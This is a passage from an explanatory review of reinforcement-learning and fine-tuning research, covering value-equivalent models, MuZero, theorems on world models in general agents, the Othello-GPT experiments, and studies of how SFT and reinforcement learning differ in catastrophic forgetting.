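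Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of permitted models shrinks in this way in general. Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the set, and it never removes the true one. If the rewards are known, the environment has S states and A actions, and the sets contain m independent policies and k independent functions, the permitted transition models have at most

S(SA − mk)

dimensions. With 10 states and 4 actions, an unconstrained model has 360 dimensions. Four policies, one for each action, and five functions leave at most 200, while ten functions leave none, so only the true model survives.

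An agent with limited capacity benefits from having many permitted models, because it can choose one that it is able to represent. Maximum likelihood may not select that model. Suppose the robot's network could represent only two distributions for the left button, (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). Their forward KL divergences from the truth are 2.30 and 0.16 nats, so maximum likelihood would select the second, which predicts the rooms much better. But the second distribution values the button at 1.17, whereas the first gives the correct value of 0.9.

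Grimm and colleagues tested this trade-off on three small control and navigation tasks. They collected data with random actions and fitted models of limited capacity, either by maximum likelihood or by matching Bellman updates. They then learned a policy from each model and tested it in the real environment. Matching Bellman updates generally gave better policies, especially when capacity was low. This directly supports the capacity argument against full prediction, although the researchers tested the models only on the tasks they had built them for.

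An agent with a single reward function needs to represent even less than these definitions suggest, because most functions v are not the values of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that several different models can give the right value for every possible policy, and that planning with any of them yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. If the rooms in the example also had coloured walls, no policy's value would depend on the colours, and the robot could predict them wrongly without making worse decisions. The colours would matter if the robot also had to find a blue room.

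### What MuZero's model can predict

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is the best-known system of this kind. AlphaZero searches using the exact rules of the game, while MuZero searches with a model it has to learn. One part of the network encodes the current observation as a list of numbers called the latent state. Another part takes the latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a predicted reward. A third part takes a latent state and outputs a value for that state and a probability for each action.

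During training, MuZero runs this model forward for several steps and compares its rewards, values and action probabilities with targets from real play and search. The loss does not require the latent state to predict the next observation. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's loss minimises an upper bound on the error in the values.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined how close real agents come to value equivalence. The team trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so the researchers could compare the reward a model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned.

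For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with each step. The longest horizons matched those used in training, which were five steps in Breakout and ten in the other two environments. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had generated their data.

The researchers then tested the models on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other environments. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This effect was small in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

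These errors limit planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed both the learned value estimates and the learned action probabilities that normally guide MuZero's search. In Cart Pole, searching with the learned model worked somewhat, but much less well than searching with the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, searching with the learned model failed completely.

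With the action probabilities restored, search did better than the probabilities alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In a separate check on Cart Pole, the probabilities kept the search on actions for which the model was more accurate. This may be one reason MuZero plays well with a model that generalises poorly.

The pattern resembles the failure of the chess networks on unusual games, and it probably has a similar cause, since MuZero learns its model from games that its own policy generates. The study doesn't show that a model trained to predict observations would have done better, because it didn't include one trained on the same data. It only suggests that a richer training signal might help a model generalise better when data are scarce.

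### The "win" button

Value equivalence permits a network to ignore much of its environment, but the network won't necessarily discard all of that information. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, and Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about this in an online discussion of Othello. The discussion began with a proposal to train a network to play legal moves, freeze it, and then train extra layers to win, in the hope that the finished player would have to use the accurate representation of the board in the frozen layers.

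Gwern expected this to fail in the limit. Othello is deterministic and has no hidden information, so fully trained players should converge on optimal play and represent only what affects the result. As an extreme case, Gwern imagined a version of Othello with a "win" button that the player can press on the first move. The optimal agent presses it and needs no information about the rest of the game. Gwern also cited chess endgame tables, which list the outcome of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces. A program using these tables plays such positions far better than any human, yet the tables contain no recognisable chess concepts.

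Turner doubted that we can learn much from such limits about the networks people actually train. Developers stop training language models well before convergence because continuing would use computing power inefficiently. Many different settings of a network's weights can also produce the same optimal policy, some with a world model and others with rules of thumb. Turner thought it more useful to ask which internal mechanisms training tends to produce from a given starting network, a question that theorems about convergence don't cover.

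Gwern partly agreed, and expected most agents outside simple problems like Othello to stop short of the optimum and keep traces of their earlier world models. A large language model installed in a robot would probably never lose most of its irrelevant knowledge. But a small, fast controller distilled from that model might lose it, and someone checking the controller's safety by examining its world model could then find the relevant parts missing.

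The button example shows that optimal behaviour can require almost no world model. However, a network that presses the button and also represents the whole board earns the same reward, so reward alone does not lead training to remove the board representation. Removing it requires some other pressure, such as limited capacity or distillation into a smaller network.

The endgame tables are a weaker example because they take the exact position as input. A network that receives only a list of moves must infer enough about the position to choose a good move, but it doesn't need to represent differences between positions that never affect the choice.

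A KL penalty changes the optimum as well. If pressing the button and winning an ordinary game earn the same reward, the reward-tilted target keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. A model that reached this target would still have to play some complete games of Othello.

### Expert games and random games

Gwern thought that Othello networks had already discarded part of the board state, since a network trained on good play seemed to have a worse world model than one trained on random legal moves. The comparison comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Othello-GPT. Both networks learned by next-token prediction, so the comparison does not test the effect of reward. They had the same eight-layer design but were trained on very different amounts of data.

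| Training games | Number of games | Illegal moves | Lowest error of a nonlinear board probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0 | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Expert play | about 112,000 | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Random legal play | 20 million | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The network trained on random games represented the board much more accurately, but it had also learned from nearly 180 times as many games, and random games reach a wider variety of positions. The comparison therefore does not separate the effects of the amount of data and its coverage.

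The ranking by illegal moves reverses when models are trained on equal numbers of expert and random games. Yuan and Søgaard used seven language models, each with and without earlier training on ordinary text. Across these 14 models, 4.8% to 19.7% of moves were illegal after training on 20,000 expert games, compared with 23.7% to 41.5% after training on 20,000 random games.

Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on games of the kind it had learned from, so this reversal does not show that models learn the rules better from expert games. Expert games are probably easier because they keep returning to similar positions. A fair test would compare the two kinds of training on the same positions, including some that experts never reach.

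Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the board each network used by changing one square at a time in its internal board and measuring the effect on the probability of its preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal had nearly all the influence. In the network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if its moves depended on strategy. A network can therefore represent the board less accurately than another and still use more of it. This result doesn't support the idea that learning from purposeful play makes a network ignore the squares that don't affect legality.

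### Agents that can pursue many goals

The button makes the rest of Othello irrelevant only because the agent has a single goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a very wide range of goals, anyone who knows how it responds to those goals can work out the transition probabilities of its environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. It sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there, at once or eventually. A goal can also allow several alternative sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

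The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. Here δ is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The theorem does not depend on the agent's architecture or training, so it applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation.

For a true transition probability P, the estimate P̂ recovered from the agent's policy satisfies

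|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and 0.022 for goals of depth 1,001. An agent that maintains only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 1,001 must still encode the probability to within 0.065.

The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1 allow an error of 0.0047, nearly five times P. A competent agent may therefore have no representation of a rare transition, even one with serious consequences.

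### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose the left button opens the two-coin room with probability 0.3, and we want to estimate that probability from the robot's choices. The robot can return to the corridor after each visit. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can wave its left arm and then press the button 20 times, succeeding if the two-coin room opens at most k times, or it can wave its right arm and then press the button 20 times, succeeding if the room opens more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

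When k is 5, the probability that the room opens at most k times is 0.416, so an optimal robot waves its right arm. When k is 6, the probability is 0.608, so it waves its left arm. The switch at 6 gives an estimate of (6 − ½)/20 = 0.275. With 200 presses, the switch comes at 60 and the estimate is 0.2975. More presses give better estimates because small differences in probability add up over many repetitions, which is why the theorem requires deep goals.

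An imperfect robot's switch point is less precise, but it still gives a useful estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse bet whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. With 20 presses, that is true only when k is 5 or 6, so the switch must come at 5, 6 or 7, and the estimate lies between 0.225 and 0.325.

The proof only requires the agent to succeed at a small family of bets about each transition, not at every goal of a given depth. These goals look artificial, but Richens and colleagues suggest that other sets of simple tasks would probably also be enough. This could explain why training on a limited set of tasks sometimes produces abilities it didn't target.

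The result is different for an agent with only immediate goals, meaning it must reach a desired state with its first action. It can act optimally by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing that action's probability of success. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy gives no bound on any individual transition probability. For example, if both buttons gave the same probabilities for the three rooms, pressing either would be optimal for every immediate goal, whatever those probabilities were.

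### Testing the extraction method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for goals of different maximum depths.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
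|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The method worked even though the agents failed some goals completely at every depth, and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. Their average failure rate was low, and the average error still fell as they learned to achieve deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses such cases by proving a similar bound that assumes average competence on a set of test goals instead of competence on every goal.

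However, each agent in the experiment was designed to build an explicit transition model from its experience and plan with it. The extraction method recovered this model from the agent's choices alone, but the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning produces a model in agents that are not designed to build one. The small gain from depth 50 to depth 600 suggests that most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

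The converse of the theorem matters for agents that are competent at only some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is not competent on the relevant goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would count as competent. The agent's behaviour is then compatible with at least two sets of transition probabilities, so no method that uses only the policy can always identify the right one.

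### Random choices and hidden states

Two of the original assumptions are unrealistic, because many agents choose actions at random and few see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that randomise, the guarantee holds only if the failure rate δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin between the two bets would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would contain no information about which bet was better. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference is large enough. The guarantee is still weaker than for deterministic agents. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the maximum error is about 0.11 instead of 0.068.

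The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so after placing its bet the agent can move at random until it has visited the right state often enough. It may never know that it has succeeded. Only the initial bet requires knowledge of the transition probability.

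If the goals referred to the agent's observations and the hidden states all looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden states. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the proof. The extension therefore doesn't show that an agent must track hidden states from its observations, as a perfect predictor of a hidden process must.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent must be able to achieve. The original bets combine a huge number of sequences, since the room can open at most six times in 20 presses in many orders. The new proof uses only choices between two sequences, one where the room opens on each of r presses and one where it stays shut on each of s presses.

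If the true probability is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers two openings in a row (probability 0.09) to ten presses without an opening (0.028), but it prefers those ten presses to three openings in a row (0.027). These two choices alone narrow the probability to between about 0.245 and 0.302. For optimal agents, the error shrinks faster with depth than in the original theorem, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

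### Breadth and depth of goals

Value equivalence and the theorem about general agents describe two ends of the same scale, although they can seem to support opposite conclusions about reinforcement learning. In the corridor example, one value function left a whole family of models possible, and adding a second ruled out all but the true one. Richens and colleagues in effect assume that the agent has to serve so many goals that its model must be accurate, apart from small errors.

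*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2026) connects the two results directly. Normally an agent uses transition probabilities to compute values, but the same equation can also recover the probabilities from the values. In the corridor, an agent that values the left button at 0.9 when every coin counts and at 0 when only a single coin counts has given us two equations:

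0.9(b + 2c) = 0.9 and 0.9b = 0

Since the three probabilities must sum to one, the only solution is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The paper proves that agents that learn values for a sufficiently rich set of reward functions implicitly encode a unique and accurate transition model.

Its experiments come closer than the earlier ones to testing ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents trained on only a handful of reward functions encoded accurate dynamics in several small environments, including Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The arm's rewards concerned only its position, yet policies trained entirely inside the model recovered from that agent were close to optimal for goals that concerned its velocity. The agent's values contained information about velocity, presumably because reaching a position depends on it.

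A broader set of goals makes more features of the environment relevant, as the goal of finding a blue room did for the colours of the walls. Deeper goals make the agent's knowledge of those features more precise, because small errors in probability change which long plan seems best. Deeper goals about coins would not teach the robot the colours unless the colours affected where the coins were.

The breadth of training therefore depends on how many distinctions between states change the agent's chance of success, not on the number of tasks. A thousand mathematics problems may all reward the same few distinctions, while two well-chosen goals can reward a distinction that a thousand others do not.

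Even a complete transition model doesn't show whether one part of the state causes another if the two change together at every step. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly for any goal in a fixed environment without knowing this. But the agent would need this knowledge if someone altered one of the parts, and an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that adapting to enough changes of this kind requires a causal model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* adds that transition probabilities generally don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions either, such as what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

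### Information in a policy and its encoding in a network

None of these results describes how a network encodes the information it needs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this point about Richens and Everitt's causal theorem, which leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. The same applies to the bets, because the extraction method combines the agent's answers to many separate goals. A table listing the best first action for every goal would pass the test, although no entry would describe the environment.

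A network could therefore contain a world model in the sense of Richens, Abel and colleagues but not in the stricter sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who require a simple function that reads the model from the activations. Value equivalence doesn't determine the format either. It constrains only the values that a model produces, so two networks with the same values could encode their states in completely different ways, and one could keep details that the values don't require.

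The extraction method also depends on knowing the agent's goal. As *Math for AI safety* explains, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model, so we can't recover both from behaviour without further assumptions. A robot that never presses the left button might believe that the button opens an empty room, or it might not want coins.

Studying behaviour can also underestimate what a network represents. An agent may have an accurate model of its environment but plan badly with it, so that transition probabilities estimated from its choices are inaccurate. A probe of its activations might still find the model.

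## Which kind of fine-tuning preserves what a model already knows

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model for a new task can damage abilities it acquired earlier. Researchers call a drastic loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Most direct comparisons have found that mode-seeking reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than mode-covering SFT, although a study from November 2026 disputes the size of the difference. One would expect the reverse, because a mode-covering objective should keep some probability on everything the model could already do, while a mode-seeking one should abandon old behaviour for whatever earns reward.

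### Gains on the new task and losses elsewhere

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared forgetting after SFT and after reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks: following precise instructions (the IFEval benchmark), answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. SFT used correct responses from a larger Llama model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. The researchers measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on the tasks a model had not trained on, which also included competition mathematics (MATH) and two safety tests.

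The table shows the results for the two largest models in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
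| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT taught both models more about following instructions, but it cost them more elsewhere in every row.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on correct answers it had generated before training began, but this did not prevent forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. SFT on a model's own correct answers has almost the same target as reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, so the target on the new task can hardly explain the gap between SFT and GRPO.

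### What the fine-tuning data leave out

SFT preserves less of the model's old abilities than expected because forward KL trains the model to cover only the distribution that the training data come from. Pretraining data contain a little of almost everything, but the fine-tuning data in these experiments contain only the new task, so no term in the loss rewards the model for keeping its old abilities.

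*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* works this out for a model that mixes an old behaviour, with weight w, and a new one, with weight 1 − w. If the two behaviours never produce the same output and the data contain only the new one, then

KL(p_new || q) = log[1/(1 − w)] + KL(p_new || q_new)

where q_new is the model's version of the new behaviour. With w = 0.75 the first term is 1.39 nats, and it reaches zero only when w does. At the optimum, the model therefore drops the old behaviour completely, even though it could represent both behaviours perfectly. The paper proves that this also happens when the two behaviours overlap.

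For reverse KL, the same paper uses a target that contains both the old and new behaviours in fixed proportions, so the optimum keeps the old behaviour at its intended share. Forward KL to that mixed target would also keep it, while reverse KL to the new behaviour alone would be infinite for any model that kept the old one. The two results therefore differ because of their targets, not the direction of the divergence. The difference still matters in practice because a KL penalty builds the target from the reference model, and SFT data usually include nothing from that model.

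The mixture doesn't account for the fact that a language model's old and new tasks come with different prompts. Training a model on answers to chemistry questions doesn't directly lower the probability of correct answers to coding questions. Its coding answers get worse because the same weights produce both, and the mixture doesn't represent this interference.

### Why the order flips between two simulations

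Chen and colleagues explored the contrast in one dimension. Their target had an old mode centred on −3, with 75% of the mass, and a new mode centred on 3.5, with 25%. The forward-KL learner trained on samples from the new mode, and the reverse-KL learner trained on its own samples. The researchers measured how much of each mode the model's distribution overlapped, and compared the two learners once the overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9.

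In the first simulation, the model was a single Gaussian that started on the old mode. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with that mode under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. As in the earlier example of one Gaussian fitted to two, the model could reach the new mode only by stretching or moving away from the old one. Forward KL stretched it more, which preserved slightly more of its overlap with the old mode.

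In the second simulation, the model had two Gaussians, one near the old mode and a spare one centred on 0.5. Forward KL now lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reverse KL moved the spare Gaussian to the new mode and left the old mode nearly intact.

The order flips because the second model can learn the new mode without moving the Gaussian that covers the old one. Under forward KL, every sample comes from the new mode and raises the weight of the spare Gaussian, which fits it best. The weights sum to one, so the old Gaussian's weight falls, and there are no samples from the old mode to raise it again. Under reverse KL, the model initially draws about three quarters of its samples from the old Gaussian. The model already roughly matches the target there, so those samples change it little. The samples from the spare Gaussian move that Gaussian towards the new mode.

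This explanation holds only if the reverse-KL target includes the old mode. If the target were the new mode alone, each sample from the old Gaussian would incur a penalty of about 50 nats, and the model would quickly forget the old mode. The result also depends on where the spare Gaussian starts, which was 3 units from the new mode. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance to between 4 and 6 units, the model trained with reverse KL began to forget as well. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect old abilities mainly when the model can already do something close to the new task.

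### Staying close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point. They compared SFT with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

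The researchers used a small network and a simple task so that they could complete the hundreds of training runs needed to find out what predicts forgetting. The network had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. The best predictor was KL(q₀ || q), the divergence of the fine-tuned model q from the starting model q₀, measured on the new task. A single curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting under both SFT and reinforcement learning. KL in the opposite direction explained 93%, and the other measures, including changes in weights and activations, explained 80% or less. For the language models, KL(q₀ || q) explained 71%.

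The parity task shows how correct training data can change a model more than necessary. One set of SFT labels called every even digit 0. These labels are always correct, but they train the network not to answer 2, 4, 6 or 8, which are also correct. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which always-correct labels stayed closest to the starting model. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. These results are the clearest evidence against blaming forward KL itself for forgetting, because the experiments changed the labels but kept the maximum-likelihood objective.

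*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified linear model, fitting a teacher's arbitrary preferences can cause errors on a task the model has already mastered. Suppose that "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct, but the teacher favours one wording. Fitting that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on both the new task and the old one. Reinforcement learning rewards all three wordings equally and leaves the boundary in place. The proof assumes exact gradients and a starting model with no preference between wordings. Real models have such preferences, and reinforcement learning can amplify them.

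Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point. With pass-or-fail rewards, they describe it as repeatedly restricting the current model to its correct outputs, then fitting the model to the result by forward KL. Under certain conditions, this converges to the correct distribution closest to the starting model. But the proof requires each fit to be nearly exact, and a single gradient update is not, so reinforcement learning may favour nearby solutions without finding the nearest one. In the earlier three-answer example, exact fits would preserve the ratio between the two correct answers, but gradient updates made it far more unequal.

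### Fresh samples from the model

GRPO trains on the current model's responses (on-policy data) and lowers the probability of wrong ones, while SFT does neither. Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry questions to test which difference protects old skills. A version of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, that trained only on correct responses preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of correct and incorrect responses, caused forgetting similar to SFT's. The protection therefore came from using on-policy data rather than from training against wrong answers.

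Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by other means. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They also ran SFT on correct responses that the model regenerated at the start of each pass through the data. This matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, whereas using responses generated once, before training, had not been enough. A likelihood objective can therefore give much of the protection associated with reinforcement learning if the samples come from a fairly recent version of the model.

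The two studies differ on how well KL from the starting model predicts forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own initial answers to general-knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When trained on the larger model's answers instead, it had a KL of 9.2 but lost only 11.9 points. Each KL estimate used only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch could be noise.

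Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a clearer exception. Their reinforcement learning model moved further from the base model in output KL than their SFT model did, yet it kept more of its earlier skills. But they tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, and they started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the two methods had different starting points. KL from the starting model seems to be useful for predicting forgetting within some experiments, but not in general.

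### Replay and starved modes

On-policy sampling can miss a rare old behaviour, just as it can miss rare correct answers. If the old behaviour makes up 1% of the model's outputs, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing no examples of it. The update then reflects only the new behaviour, even though the reverse-KL objective still favours keeping the old one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* calls this old-mode starvation.

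The remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into training. If each draw has a 10% chance of being a replayed old example and otherwise comes from the model, the chance that a batch of 64 contains no old behaviour falls to about 0.06%. Reweighting the samples keeps the reverse-KL objective unchanged on average, and no sample needs a weight above 1.11. With forward KL, replay changes the objective. If 10% of the data show the old behaviour, the best model gives it a probability of 10%. Adding old outputs to the model's distribution, but not to the training data, does not train the model to keep them.

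Reverse KL can also distort an old behaviour that the model already represents accurately. The paper's bound on this effect shrinks as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the old and new modes in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 for modes two standard deviations apart and 0.011 for six, so the guarantee is weakest when the new task closely resembles an old one. Training for reward with too weak a KL penalty can still make the model lose the old mode altogether, because the target distribution then gives more weight to the mode with the higher reward.

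A model can replay earlier tasks without the original training data by generating its own examples. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a small model do this before it learned each new task. Ordinary training on a sequence of four arithmetic and sorting tasks destroyed the earlier skills, while training that included the generated examples preserved them completely. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, a penalty on KL(q₀ || q) over self-generated text removed almost all the forgetting. Both methods use forward KL, but on data that include what the model needs to keep.

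*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar benefits for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one task after another. The model's retention score, which is negative when it forgets earlier tasks, improved from −13.93 to −0.65 with a 10% replay budget and to −2.29 with a 1% budget.

Replay works only if the model has room for both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to small models that had learned mostly English, while penalizing changes to their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to capacity, and every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Changing the divergence or the sampling method can't avoid that trade-off.

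### The dispute over learning rates

The strongest challenge to the original finding concerns the learning rate and batch size used for SFT. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. They first ran SFT with the learning rates in the published training script, then with rates five to ten times lower and batches of 16 or 32 examples instead of 128. Each cell gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

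| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared without any change to the objective or the source of the data. The gap between SFT and GRPO also disappeared for the 8-billion-parameter model learning general knowledge, but GRPO still caused less forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues had reported that a lower learning rate made the model learn too little during SFT, but they tested this using answers from the model being trained rather than from a stronger model.

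Tuning may not explain everything, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best results from a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The studies conflict directly on the chemistry questions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost substantial skill on other tasks as SFT brought them to high accuracy on these questions. Joshi and colleagues found settings at which the 7-billion-parameter model gained 34.6 points on the questions and lost only 1.4 elsewhere. The two studies measured forgetting on different benchmarks, but it isn't clear that this accounts for the disagreement.

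On-policy training also kept some advantage after tuning. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which a copy of the model is given a worked example and used to score the model's own attempts. On questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, though it still caused severe forgetting at the highest ones. It uses forward KL at each token, so its advantage again comes from on-policy sampling rather than a mode-seeking divergence.

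How much a model forgets also depends on which model wrote its training responses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model on a Qwen model's responses, and the Gemma model forgot much more broadly. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions unlike its training data, the smaller Qwen model even outperformed the models trained by reinforcement learning. But large losses are still common in practice. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT reduced scores for general capabilities by an average of 33.2 points.

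On this evidence, SFT easily causes forgetting under common settings, but not inevitably, and on-policy data make forgetting easier to avoid. None of these studies shows that a mode-seeking divergence is what preserves old knowledge.

### What retained scores say about representations

A fine-tuned model can score lower because it responds differently, even if it still has the knowledge being tested. After Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on bar exam questions with SFT, its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 52.9% on MATH, but only from 71.8% to 71.6% on MMLU. MATH requires a written solution, while MMLU only requires a choice between given options. At the highest learning rate they tested, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks with free-form responses and by 3 to 8 points on tasks with fixed options, across methods and new tasks. The two groups of tasks test different abilities, so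 this difference does not prove that the knowledge survived. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats.

In one extreme case reported by Chen and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate in a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. The model had probably stopped answering in a conversational form, since it seems unlikely that a few thousand number puzzles erased everything it knew about other subjects. Earlier studies that Chen and colleagues cite recovered seemingly forgotten abilities with a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining.

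A stable score is also inconclusive, because benchmarks sample only a small part of what a model can do. The chess networks described earlier almost always made legal moves in ordinary games but failed against an adversary. Fine-tuning could damage a world model in ways that appear only in unusual cases, without affecting any of the benchmarks. It could also change how the model computes its answers without changing the answers themselves.

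A fine-tuning method that stays close to the starting model preserves that model's errors along with its knowledge, so even perfect preservation would not make a world model more coherent. If a network's internal map contains impossible streets after pretraining, fine-tuning that changes the network as little as possible will probably keep them.

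## What reinforcement learning changes inside a language model

Researchers have also compared models' activations and weights before and after fine-tuning, because benchmark scores alone don't reveal what changes inside a model. They mostly find that reinforcement learning changes a language model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, but they disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes better use of old ones.

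### Instruments for comparing models

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation vector from just a few of them. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

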